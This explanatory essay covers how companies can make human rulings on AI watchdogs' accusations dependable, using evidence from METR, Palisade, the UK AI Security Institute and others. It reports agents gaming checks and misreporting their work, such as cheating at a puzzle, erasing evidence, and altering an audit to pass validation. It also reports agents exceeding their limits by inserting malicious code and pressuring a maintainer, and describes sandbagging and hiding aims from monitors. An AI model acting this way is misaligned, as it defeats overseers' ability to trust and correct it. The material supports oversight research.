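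METR's tests of AI monitors suggest that judging intent often requires evidence beyond the act itself. Hiding the model's chain of thought from the monitors barely affected their ability to detect reward hacking, but clearly reduced their ability to detect sandbagging. This is because a program that breaks the rules is visible in the model's output, while a deliberately bad answer can look like an honest mistake. The reward-hacking result is uncertain because METR had few such transcripts with visible reasoning. METR also expects that realistic sandbagging may look harmless in any single transcript, and that people may have to compare a model's performance across many tasks to find it.

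Even an explicit statement in a chain of thought can mislead a judge about where the model's aim came from. METR found no natural examples of severe sandbagging, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or perform badly on them. Claude often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model remove the mentions to make the aim seem to be Claude's own. A judge who read only the edited transcript would see Claude write that it wanted to sabotage the task, and could easily conclude that nobody had asked it to.

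Researchers can also write down in advance how to handle doubtful cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes rubrics that give AI reviewers a definition of each behaviour, a procedure for deciding whether it occurred, and worked examples. The reviewer can mark a case as a "tough call" and, separately, as severe. The researchers ran the rubrics on 100 random transcripts, compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand, and revised the wording after checking the severe cases.

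### Judging claims from the public

In *Misalignment Bounty*, Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) invited the public to submit examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the competition in August and September 2025. The organisers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model on each submission, had an AI judge examine the logs, and then analysed every example themselves. They gave prizes to nine of the 295 submissions.

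This is much lower than the share of true claims may have been, because the eight criteria covered more than whether the claim was true:

- The misbehaviour had to arise without contrived prompts, cause real harm or break an ethical rule, and present a threat that non-experts could grasp.
- The scenario had to be plausible and within the abilities of current or near-future AI.
- The organisers also wanted cases that were new, easy to explain in two or three sentences and likely to spread widely.

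A real example of a familiar behaviour, such as cheating at chess, could therefore fail. People could also keep adjusting a submission until the agent misbehaved, so neither the winners nor the 3% show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

The winning entries leave much room for interpretation, even when the facts are clear from the log. In the top entry, an agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by working out every move itself. It instead wrote a program to generate all 255 moves, which the instructions explicitly prohibited, and later tried to remove evidence that the game had detected cheating. The explicit rule makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but only a puzzle was at stake.

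A financial audit case is less clear. The agent ran an audit that reported no suspicious transactions, and a checking program rejected the result because there were too few. The agent then broadened the definition of a suspicious transaction, altered the report and also fixed a genuine bug in the audit software. When asked how it had done the task, it refused to explain. Turtayev and colleagues described this as covert. But the agent had been told in its prompt that the company needed a successful validation, so it may have treated passing the check as the task.

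In a third entry, an agent had to destroy unsafe AI systems and release safe ones. One system could not be destroyed and kept asking for release in replies the entrant had scripted. The agent eventually released it. Turtayev and colleagues wrote that the scripted system had tricked the agent, but the agent may have tried the only other command after the first kept failing. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could remove the persuasive messages and see whether the agent still released the system. The organisers did not test such variations, but they published the submissions so that others could.

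### Reading scheming into anecdotes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make that missing comparison one of their main complaints in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Their paper compares attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes with research claiming that AI models scheme, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

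The ape researchers had strong reasons to hope for success, spent years with the animals and remembered their best moments, such as when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded all the exchanges between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. His analysis showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, and support for the research collapsed.

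Summerfield and colleagues made four criticisms of the research on scheming. It relies heavily on anecdotes. Many studies lack a hypothesis and a control condition. Researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as evidence of scheming. They also attribute beliefs and desires to models without enough support when they describe results.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had deceived a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out automated programs. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the site on behalf of the model, which couldn't browse the web. Summerfield and colleagues accepted a chess study's finding that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but they objected to counting unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, since an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

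They also proposed a test for whether a result seems alarming mainly because of the frightening story around it. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and then tell it to shut down. If the model sometimes keeps going, the researchers may report that it resists shutdown. They could create the same conflict by requiring a model to recommend one dessert and then letting it learn that another is better. If the model alternated between the two, nobody would call that a threat to humanity. A judge could apply this test to an accusation by asking whether the agent's behaviour would still suggest a hidden aim if the subject were harmless.

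Summerfield and colleagues argued that the risk of scheming in future models is serious enough to warrant better evidence. They did not claim that such scheming is impossible or unlikely.

Their concern about exaggerated retellings still applies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside four AI companies "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* dropped the "plausibly" and added that the models would be pursuing "their own independent goals". A judge who read only the 80,000 Hours version would start with a stronger belief in hostile intent than METR expressed.

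### How researchers answer the objection

Staged experiments can be useful even if they don't show what models do in normal use. Anthropic describes its staged tests of agents as "early warning signs" of failures that developers should study before giving agents more authority, and it publishes all the transcripts, which lets other people look for nudges in the prompts. This is a reasonable defence of running the tests, but a judge deciding what a particular agent meant needs evidence about that agent.

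Incidents outside staged tests provide a second answer. METR's catalogue excludes experiments designed to provoke misbehaviour, and METR believes that most of the 24 public cases happened during real use. So the evidence no longer depends entirely on invented scenarios. But METR chose the most interesting of its own cases, which leaves it open to the complaint about selection that Summerfield and colleagues made.

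One case from the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026 is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network, but it instead tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. According to Associated Press, Anthropic's review found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. If the model had attacked only because it thought the project was part of the simulation, being told that the people were real should have stopped it.

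Even so, the model was apparently trying to complete its assigned task. Its persistence is evidence that it would use forbidden methods, but not that it had a secret goal of its own. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that some of the institute's prompts were misconfigured, though in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task properly. Critics quoted by Associated Press blame many such incidents on companies' poor security, which may explain how an agent succeeded but not why it tried.

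Better experiments could answer more of these questions. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a member of another team at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that researchers need models of how an AI makes decisions to test theories about misalignment. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to analyse the training data of models involved in serious incidents and to run those models, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do with the main model.

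### Whether a verdict needs to include intent

An act can be dangerous regardless of what the AI intended. In October 2026, three US government agencies published voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits of their task or of human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing them. Investigators can apply this definition without deciding what the agent was trying to achieve. They still have to decide whether the action was significant, which OpenAI's staff misjudged in June.

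Leaving out intent also makes true accusations more likely to succeed. Suppose the judges correctly confirm the act in 95% of cases, the danger in 80% and the intent in 60%, and that these rulings are independent. If the judges must confirm all three, they uphold 46% of accusations that are true in every respect. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 1 for failure, the watchdog then loses about 0.09 on average by reporting a danger, even when it is certain. If the judges must confirm only the act and the danger, they uphold 76%, and the watchdog gains 0.52 on average. Requiring proof of intent would also block some false accusations, but in this example it would train the watchdog to stay silent.

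Intent still matters when people decide what to do with the actor. If the payment agent misunderstood the code, a clearer comment may prevent the next mistake. If it understood the code and removed the check to get a better score, it may look for another shortcut once the company protects that check. The company needs to know which explanation is more likely before it gives the agent access to other systems.

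Using judges' rulings on intent as a training reward could destroy some of the evidence those rulings rely on. If judges infer intent mainly from the chain of thought, an actor that writes harmless-looking reasoning will receive fewer penalties for the same acts. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study suggesting that models learned to stop revealing their aims in their reasoning when developers monitored it to prevent cheating.

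## Ways to make human verdicts dependable

A middle view between the optimists and the sceptics is that people can judge some accusations dependably if a company sets the conditions in advance. The company decides what evidence an accusation must contain, what the judges see, how many of them rule and how it will measure their errors. An accusation that doesn't meet the conditions can still go to investigators, but the company doesn't reward or penalise any AI based on the outcome. Fixing the standard early helps because a judge who has just read a persuasive accusation may lower the standard to fit it.

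### Evidence the judge can rerun or look up

In the payment example, the watchdog would have to name the deleted check and supply a test that submits the same payment twice. The judge runs the test on the code from before and after the agent's changes. If the customer pays once with the old code and twice with the new, the changes caused the double charge. If the customer pays twice both times, the fault existed before the agent's changes, and a judge who had tested only the new code would have upheld a false accusation.

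The test gives the same result however well the watchdog writes, so this rule protects judges against persuasion and invented evidence. A company could also limit each accusation to one claim. The watchdog then couldn't win by making more claims than the judge has time to check, which was the main advantage of the AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

Even when a test succeeds, the judge must decide how much the fault matters, as curl's maintainers had to. The watchdog may also learn to write tests that succeed for the wrong reason, for example by switching off a protection that the live system uses, so the judge must check the test's settings. Some acts, such as deleting a live database, can only be repeated safely on a copy.

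The rule also excludes dangers that no test or single passage can show, so a company would need a separate way to look for those.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

In a Google DeepMind experiment, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) compared different kinds of AI help. They asked people recruited online to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned from them and gave a verdict. Groups averaging 72 people saw different parts of this output.

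The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker was right about only 60.5% of them, and people working without help did better. The table shows how often participants were right when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| What participants saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
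| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than with no help |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | About the same as with no help | About the same as with no help |

Quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when it was right, but they also led people to accept its mistakes, so they produced no significant overall gain. People over-relied on the AI even though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong.

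A watchdog's accusation is a verdict, so a company can't show a judge the accusation while hiding the verdict. It could instead send the judge the evidence with a neutral question, such as "Can a customer now be charged twice?", and mix in similar questions about changes the watchdog considered harmless. The judge then couldn't infer the watchdog's opinion from being asked. The extra questions would take judges' time, and Jain and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

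The fact-checker also had no incentive to mislead the participants, unlike a watchdog in training. A watchdog rewarded when its accusations are upheld could learn to choose genuine quotations that give a false impression.

Quotations also stopped making a detectable difference on the difficult sentences in a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice. Their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall than giving them no help. A company would therefore have to repeat such comparisons as its judges gain experience.

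### Letting another AI answer the accusation

The watchdog may leave out evidence that favours the actor, so a company could let the actor, or a separate AI assigned to defend it, reply. An opponent's replies helped the judges in most of the debates about hidden stories.

The last row of the table shows that two opposing arguments aren't enough by themselves. Participants who saw them avoided over-reliance but did not benefit from the fact-checker's good work, and they were significantly less accurate than those who saw only quotations and search results. Neither argument answered the other, so the AI had no chance to expose a false claim or narrow the dispute. Both arguments also came from the same fact-checker, about sentences it was already unsure of.

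A company could require the defending AI to dispute a particular piece of evidence and support its reply with something the judge can check. The watchdog can then respond once. If the defending AI offers nothing the judge can check, the judge rules on the original evidence. This takes longer than reading the accusation alone, and it still fails when the defending AI finds a misleading reply that the watchdog can't refute.

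### Scoring the watchdog's probabilities

A watchdog that can only accuse or stay silent doesn't reveal how sure it is. A company could ask it for a probability, r, that the judge would rule the act dangerous, and penalise it by

(r − v)²

where v is 1 if the judge does so and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. If q is the true chance of such a ruling, the average penalty is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which is smallest when r = q. The watchdog therefore does best by stating the probability it expects.

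The Brier score improves on the simple reward when judges uphold 45% of true accusations and 20% of false ones. With those judges, the simple reward trained the watchdog to stay silent. Under the Brier score, the watchdog would state 0.45 for an act it is certain is dangerous and 0.20 for one it is certain is harmless, so the company can still tell the two apart.

But the watchdog is predicting the ruling, not the truth. To recover its estimate of the danger, p, the company has to correct for the judges' error rates:

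p = (r − f)/(s − f)

If s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a watchdog's report of 0.55 means an even chance of danger. The watchdog would report 0.20 for an act that is certainly harmless, but a company that wrongly believed f was 0.05 would interpret that as an 18% chance of danger. If s equals f, the company can't work out the chance of danger from the watchdog's report.

The company can calculate a score only for acts that somebody judges. If it sends judges only the acts that the watchdog rates as likely to be dangerous, the watchdog can keep any danger from being examined by giving it a low probability. Random checks help little when dangers are rare. If 10 tasks in a million are dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including one.

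Jain and colleagues provide some evidence that an AI's confidence can help decide when to use its verdict and when to use people's. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. This matched its accuracy fairly well. They then accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of unaided people for the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the majority vote alone. They chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences, so the improvement may be slightly overstated.

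When people also had the quotations, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of this increase may have come from practice, because participants in earlier rounds could take part again. In the later round with more experienced people, who had no AI help, the combined accuracy reached 90.3%.

A company could copy this arrangement by sending people only the accusations the watchdog is unsure about. During training, however, a watchdog could then avoid human judgement by making false accusations confidently, so judges would also need to rule on a random share of the confident accusations. Judges shouldn't see the watchdog's probability before they rule, because participants who saw the fact-checker's verdict and confidence together relied too much on the fact-checker.

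### Training models to write what people can check

The measures so far accept the actor's and watchdog's work as it comes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make the work itself easier to check. They call this property legibility. Their method, developed at OpenAI, trains a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, can judge:

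1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, train both models again from their starting points and repeat the process.

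The small verifier stands in for human judges, who would be too slow and expensive to use for every solution. To test whether the benefit carried over to humans, the researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements.

Kirchner and colleagues found that people judged a model's solutions more slowly and less accurately after it had been trained only to get the right answer. Some of its later solutions were almost unintelligible. Under the prover-verifier method, people got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training went on. By the end, those solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. But the model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

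Training in the sneaky role also produced subtler errors. Judges became worse at spotting them over successive rounds, but this was a pilot study with only ten judges. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue could have affected their accuracy.

Rewarding the prover for correctness seems important to the method. In a variant that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the same pilot found no significant change in people's accuracy. Later in 2024, experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed that training for human approval can make wrong answers harder to detect.

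Developers of a watchdog scheme could train the actor to write code whose safety a small model can check, and train the watchdog to write accusations that are easy to test. Both kinds of training need problems with known answers, which are scarce for the dangers that matter most. Kirchner and colleagues studied only one set of fairly easy mathematics problems. Their method worked when training the verifier took between about a sixtieth and a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but not when the verifier was ten times smaller still or as large as the prover.

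One proposal is to have one model solve the problem freely and another turn the solution into a clear explanation, which might reduce the loss in performance. A judge would then check whether the explanation proves the answer, even if it doesn't describe how the first model found it.

### Using several judges

A company can also ask several people to rule separately. If each of three judges upholds 5% of false accusations, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two uphold the same false accusation is

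3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. The same calculation raises a true-uphold rate of 90% to 97%. In the earlier example with 9 true accusations and 1,000 false ones, a three-person panel would uphold 8.7 true and 7.3 false accusations. About 55% of the accusations it upheld would be true, instead of 14% with one judge.

Having three judges read every accusation would take about 1,500 hours, mostly spent on accusations that a single judge would have rejected. It takes less time to give every accusation to one judge and send only the upheld ones to two more, at least one of whom must agree. The judges then uphold 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²), or 0.49%, of false accusations and 89% of true ones. The two extra judges need 58 hours in total.

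These gains disappear if all three judges wrongly uphold the same accusations. If half of each judge's errors are shared by all three and the other half are independent, a majority vote upholds 2.7% of false accusations.

Real judges often make the same errors. In the first round of the fact-checking study, individual participants were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five people raised this only to 80.6%. Five people with independent errors would have reached about 90%.

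A company could make judges less likely to share the same mistakes by choosing people with different expertise and having them rule before they discuss the case. It also shouldn't reveal the first judge's verdict to later judges. They could infer that verdict if they only received accusations the first judge had upheld, so the company should mix in some that the first judge rejected. But a larger panel won't help if none of the available experts understands what the accusation is about.

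### Testing the judges on known cases

To know whether these methods work, a company has to measure its judges' errors. It can do this by mixing real accusations with others it already knows to be true or false, without telling the judges which are which.

If the false-uphold rate is f, the chance that judges correctly reject 600 known-false accusations in a row is (1 − f)^600, which is 4.9% when f is 0.5%. So if the judges make no errors in 600 cases, the company can be 95% confident that f is below about 0.5%. When there are no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. With one error in 600, the limit rises to about 0.8%, and the company would need about 950 cases with only one error to bring it back to 0.5%.

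At half an hour each, 600 cases take 300 hours and give only an average rate across judges and kinds of danger. If ten judges take 60 cases each and make no errors, any one judge's false-uphold rate could still be almost 5%. The same is true of the rate for each kind of danger if the company divides the cases among ten kinds.

The true-uphold rate needs less precision. If judges uphold 90 of 100 known-true accusations, the company can place s roughly between 82% and 95%.

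Adding known cases also raises the share of true accusations that judges see. In the earlier example, adding 600 false accusations and 100 true ones raises it from 0.9% to about 6%. Judges would no longer go for weeks without seeing a true accusation, and the company could tell them afterwards whether they had ruled correctly on the known cases. But the measured rates may hold only while the mix stays the same, since people's willingness to say "yes" can change with the share of true cases and with feedback.

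Made-up cases may be easier to judge than real ones. Somebody who plants a danger has to think of it first, so planted dangers tend to be ones that people can imagine and describe. Researchers often get examples of misbehaviour by instructing a model to misbehave, as METR did for most of the confirmed cases in its labelled transcripts, and the result may be more obvious than misbehaviour that arises without instructions. Made-up false accusations may also be easier to spot than those from a watchdog trained against the judges, which learns to make the kinds of false accusation that judges have believed.

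A company could make the test harder by training a copy of the watchdog to write the most convincing accusations it can against work that experts have carefully confirmed is harmless. The copy's task resembles the sneaky role of the prover, whose deliberately flawed solutions Kirchner and colleagues suggest using to train AI critics. Past accusations that later proved true or false would also be useful test cases, though they leave out dangers that never came to light.

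### Auditing some real rulings in depth

Usually no one knows whether a real accusation is true, but a company can get closer to the answer by examining a few cases much more thoroughly. Karnofsky suggested examining AI-written code that had passed the normal checks, with 100 times the usual effort. The company would use its best human examiners, AI examiners with a lot of computing power, and methods for dividing the work into smaller questions. It could also re-examine decisions from early in training once it had better AI tools.

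An accusation that normally takes half an hour to judge would take 50 hours to audit. If 5% of rulings were wrong and audits caught every error, auditing 60 randomly chosen rulings would take 3,000 hours and have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong ruling. The sample should include both upheld and rejected accusations, so the company learns about both kinds of error.

Karnofsky thought a company that found a problem this way should conclude that its methods were not working well enough, look for fundamental improvements and warn others. He thought it probably shouldn't just penalise the AI and continue.

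An audit helps most when the original judges lacked time or tools, and less when nobody understands the subject or when an argument contains an error that even experts can't locate.

### Keeping a record the actor cannot alter

Judges and auditors need an accurate record of what the actor did, and the Hugging Face case showed that agents may alter it. One protection is to have a separate system write the record while the actor works, without giving the actor permission to change it.

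The system can also make later changes to the log detectable. With each entry, it stores a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. If another organisation has kept a copy of the latest hash, it can recalculate the sequence and see that the result no longer matches its copy. This shows whether somebody has changed the log, but not whether the log was complete or the actor's statements in it were true. An agent may still act or communicate through a channel that the system doesn't record.

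A log of an agent's actions may not show why it took them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers also keep system documentation and information about the tools the agent used, and give investigators both on request. The paper divides causes into those in the system, such as its training data, those in the context, such as malicious instructions in a document, and cognitive ones, such as misunderstanding a request. In the payment example, a record of every file the agent read could show whether any of them contained an instruction to remove the check.

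METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AIs have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found several in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems earlier in the year. These tests show that outsiders can find weaknesses the companies had missed, but they did not measure how often an AI would exploit them.

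### Bringing in outside investigators

The company that trains the actor and watchdog usually also chooses the judges and controls the evidence. For the most serious incidents, METR called in July 2026 for independent researchers to lead the investigation or at least review it in depth. According to The Decoder, it wants them to establish:

- which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards;
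- how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause.

To answer these questions, investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models in similar situations. They would also use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. METR thinks it would help to retrain a model without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

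The investigators in the Hugging Face case had much less access than this. Redwood Research adds that they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their scope.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A company couldn't investigate every accusation this thoroughly, but it could agree in advance which kinds of incident would trigger a full investigation. Otherwise, it would have to decide whether to admit investigators when it had the most to lose from their findings.

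### One accusation from start to finish

Suppose the payment company adopts these measures together. Before training begins, it tests its judges on accusations about payment code, using the rule that two more people review whatever the first judge upholds. The judges uphold 89% of the known-true accusations and none of the 600 known-false ones. The agent then makes its forty changes, and the case proceeds as follows:

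1. **The record.** A separate system logs every file the agent reads and every command it runs. The company checks the hashes before anyone uses the log as evidence.
2. **The accusation.** The watchdog names the change that deleted the check and supplies a test that submits one payment twice. Its stated probability, corrected for the judges' error rates, implies a 30% chance that the accusation is true.
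3. **The reply.** A defending AI argues that the bank rejects repeated payments and cites the bank's documentation. The watchdog answers that the company's live settings have turned that protection off, and gives the line where the judge can see this.
4. **The first ruling.** An engineer receives the evidence and a neutral question, but not the watchdog's probability. She confirms the live settings and runs the test on both versions of the code. The customer pays once with the old version and twice with the new one. She rules that the agent deleted the check and, because the fault affects every customer whose payment is sent twice, that this was dangerous.
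5. **The other judges.** Two more engineers run the test without knowing her decision. One agrees, and the other thinks the company would refund customers quickly enough to avoid serious harm. The company upholds the accusation.

Before the rulings, the odds that the accusation was true were 3 to 7. If the panel upholds 89% of true accusations and 0.5% of false ones, its decision to uphold the accusation multiplies those odds by 178, raising the probability that it is true to about 99%. If real false accusations fool the panel 2.5% of the time, five times as often as the made-up ones could have, the probability is about 94%.

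The company restores the check, rewards the watchdog and penalises the actor. It investigates intent separately by rerunning the task with a comment explaining what the check does, and doesn't use the result as a training reward. The company has reason not to assume the worst at this stage. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a harmful act alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned, and researchers who have looked further into alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

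A month later, the company happens to select this ruling for a 50-hour audit. The auditors find that the settings file the engineers consulted was out of date and that the bank's protection had been on all along. The company has therefore trained both AIs on a false accusation, so it restores copies of the models saved before the ruling and rechecks every other verdict that relied on the same file. It also adds the case to the known-false accusations it uses to test its judges.
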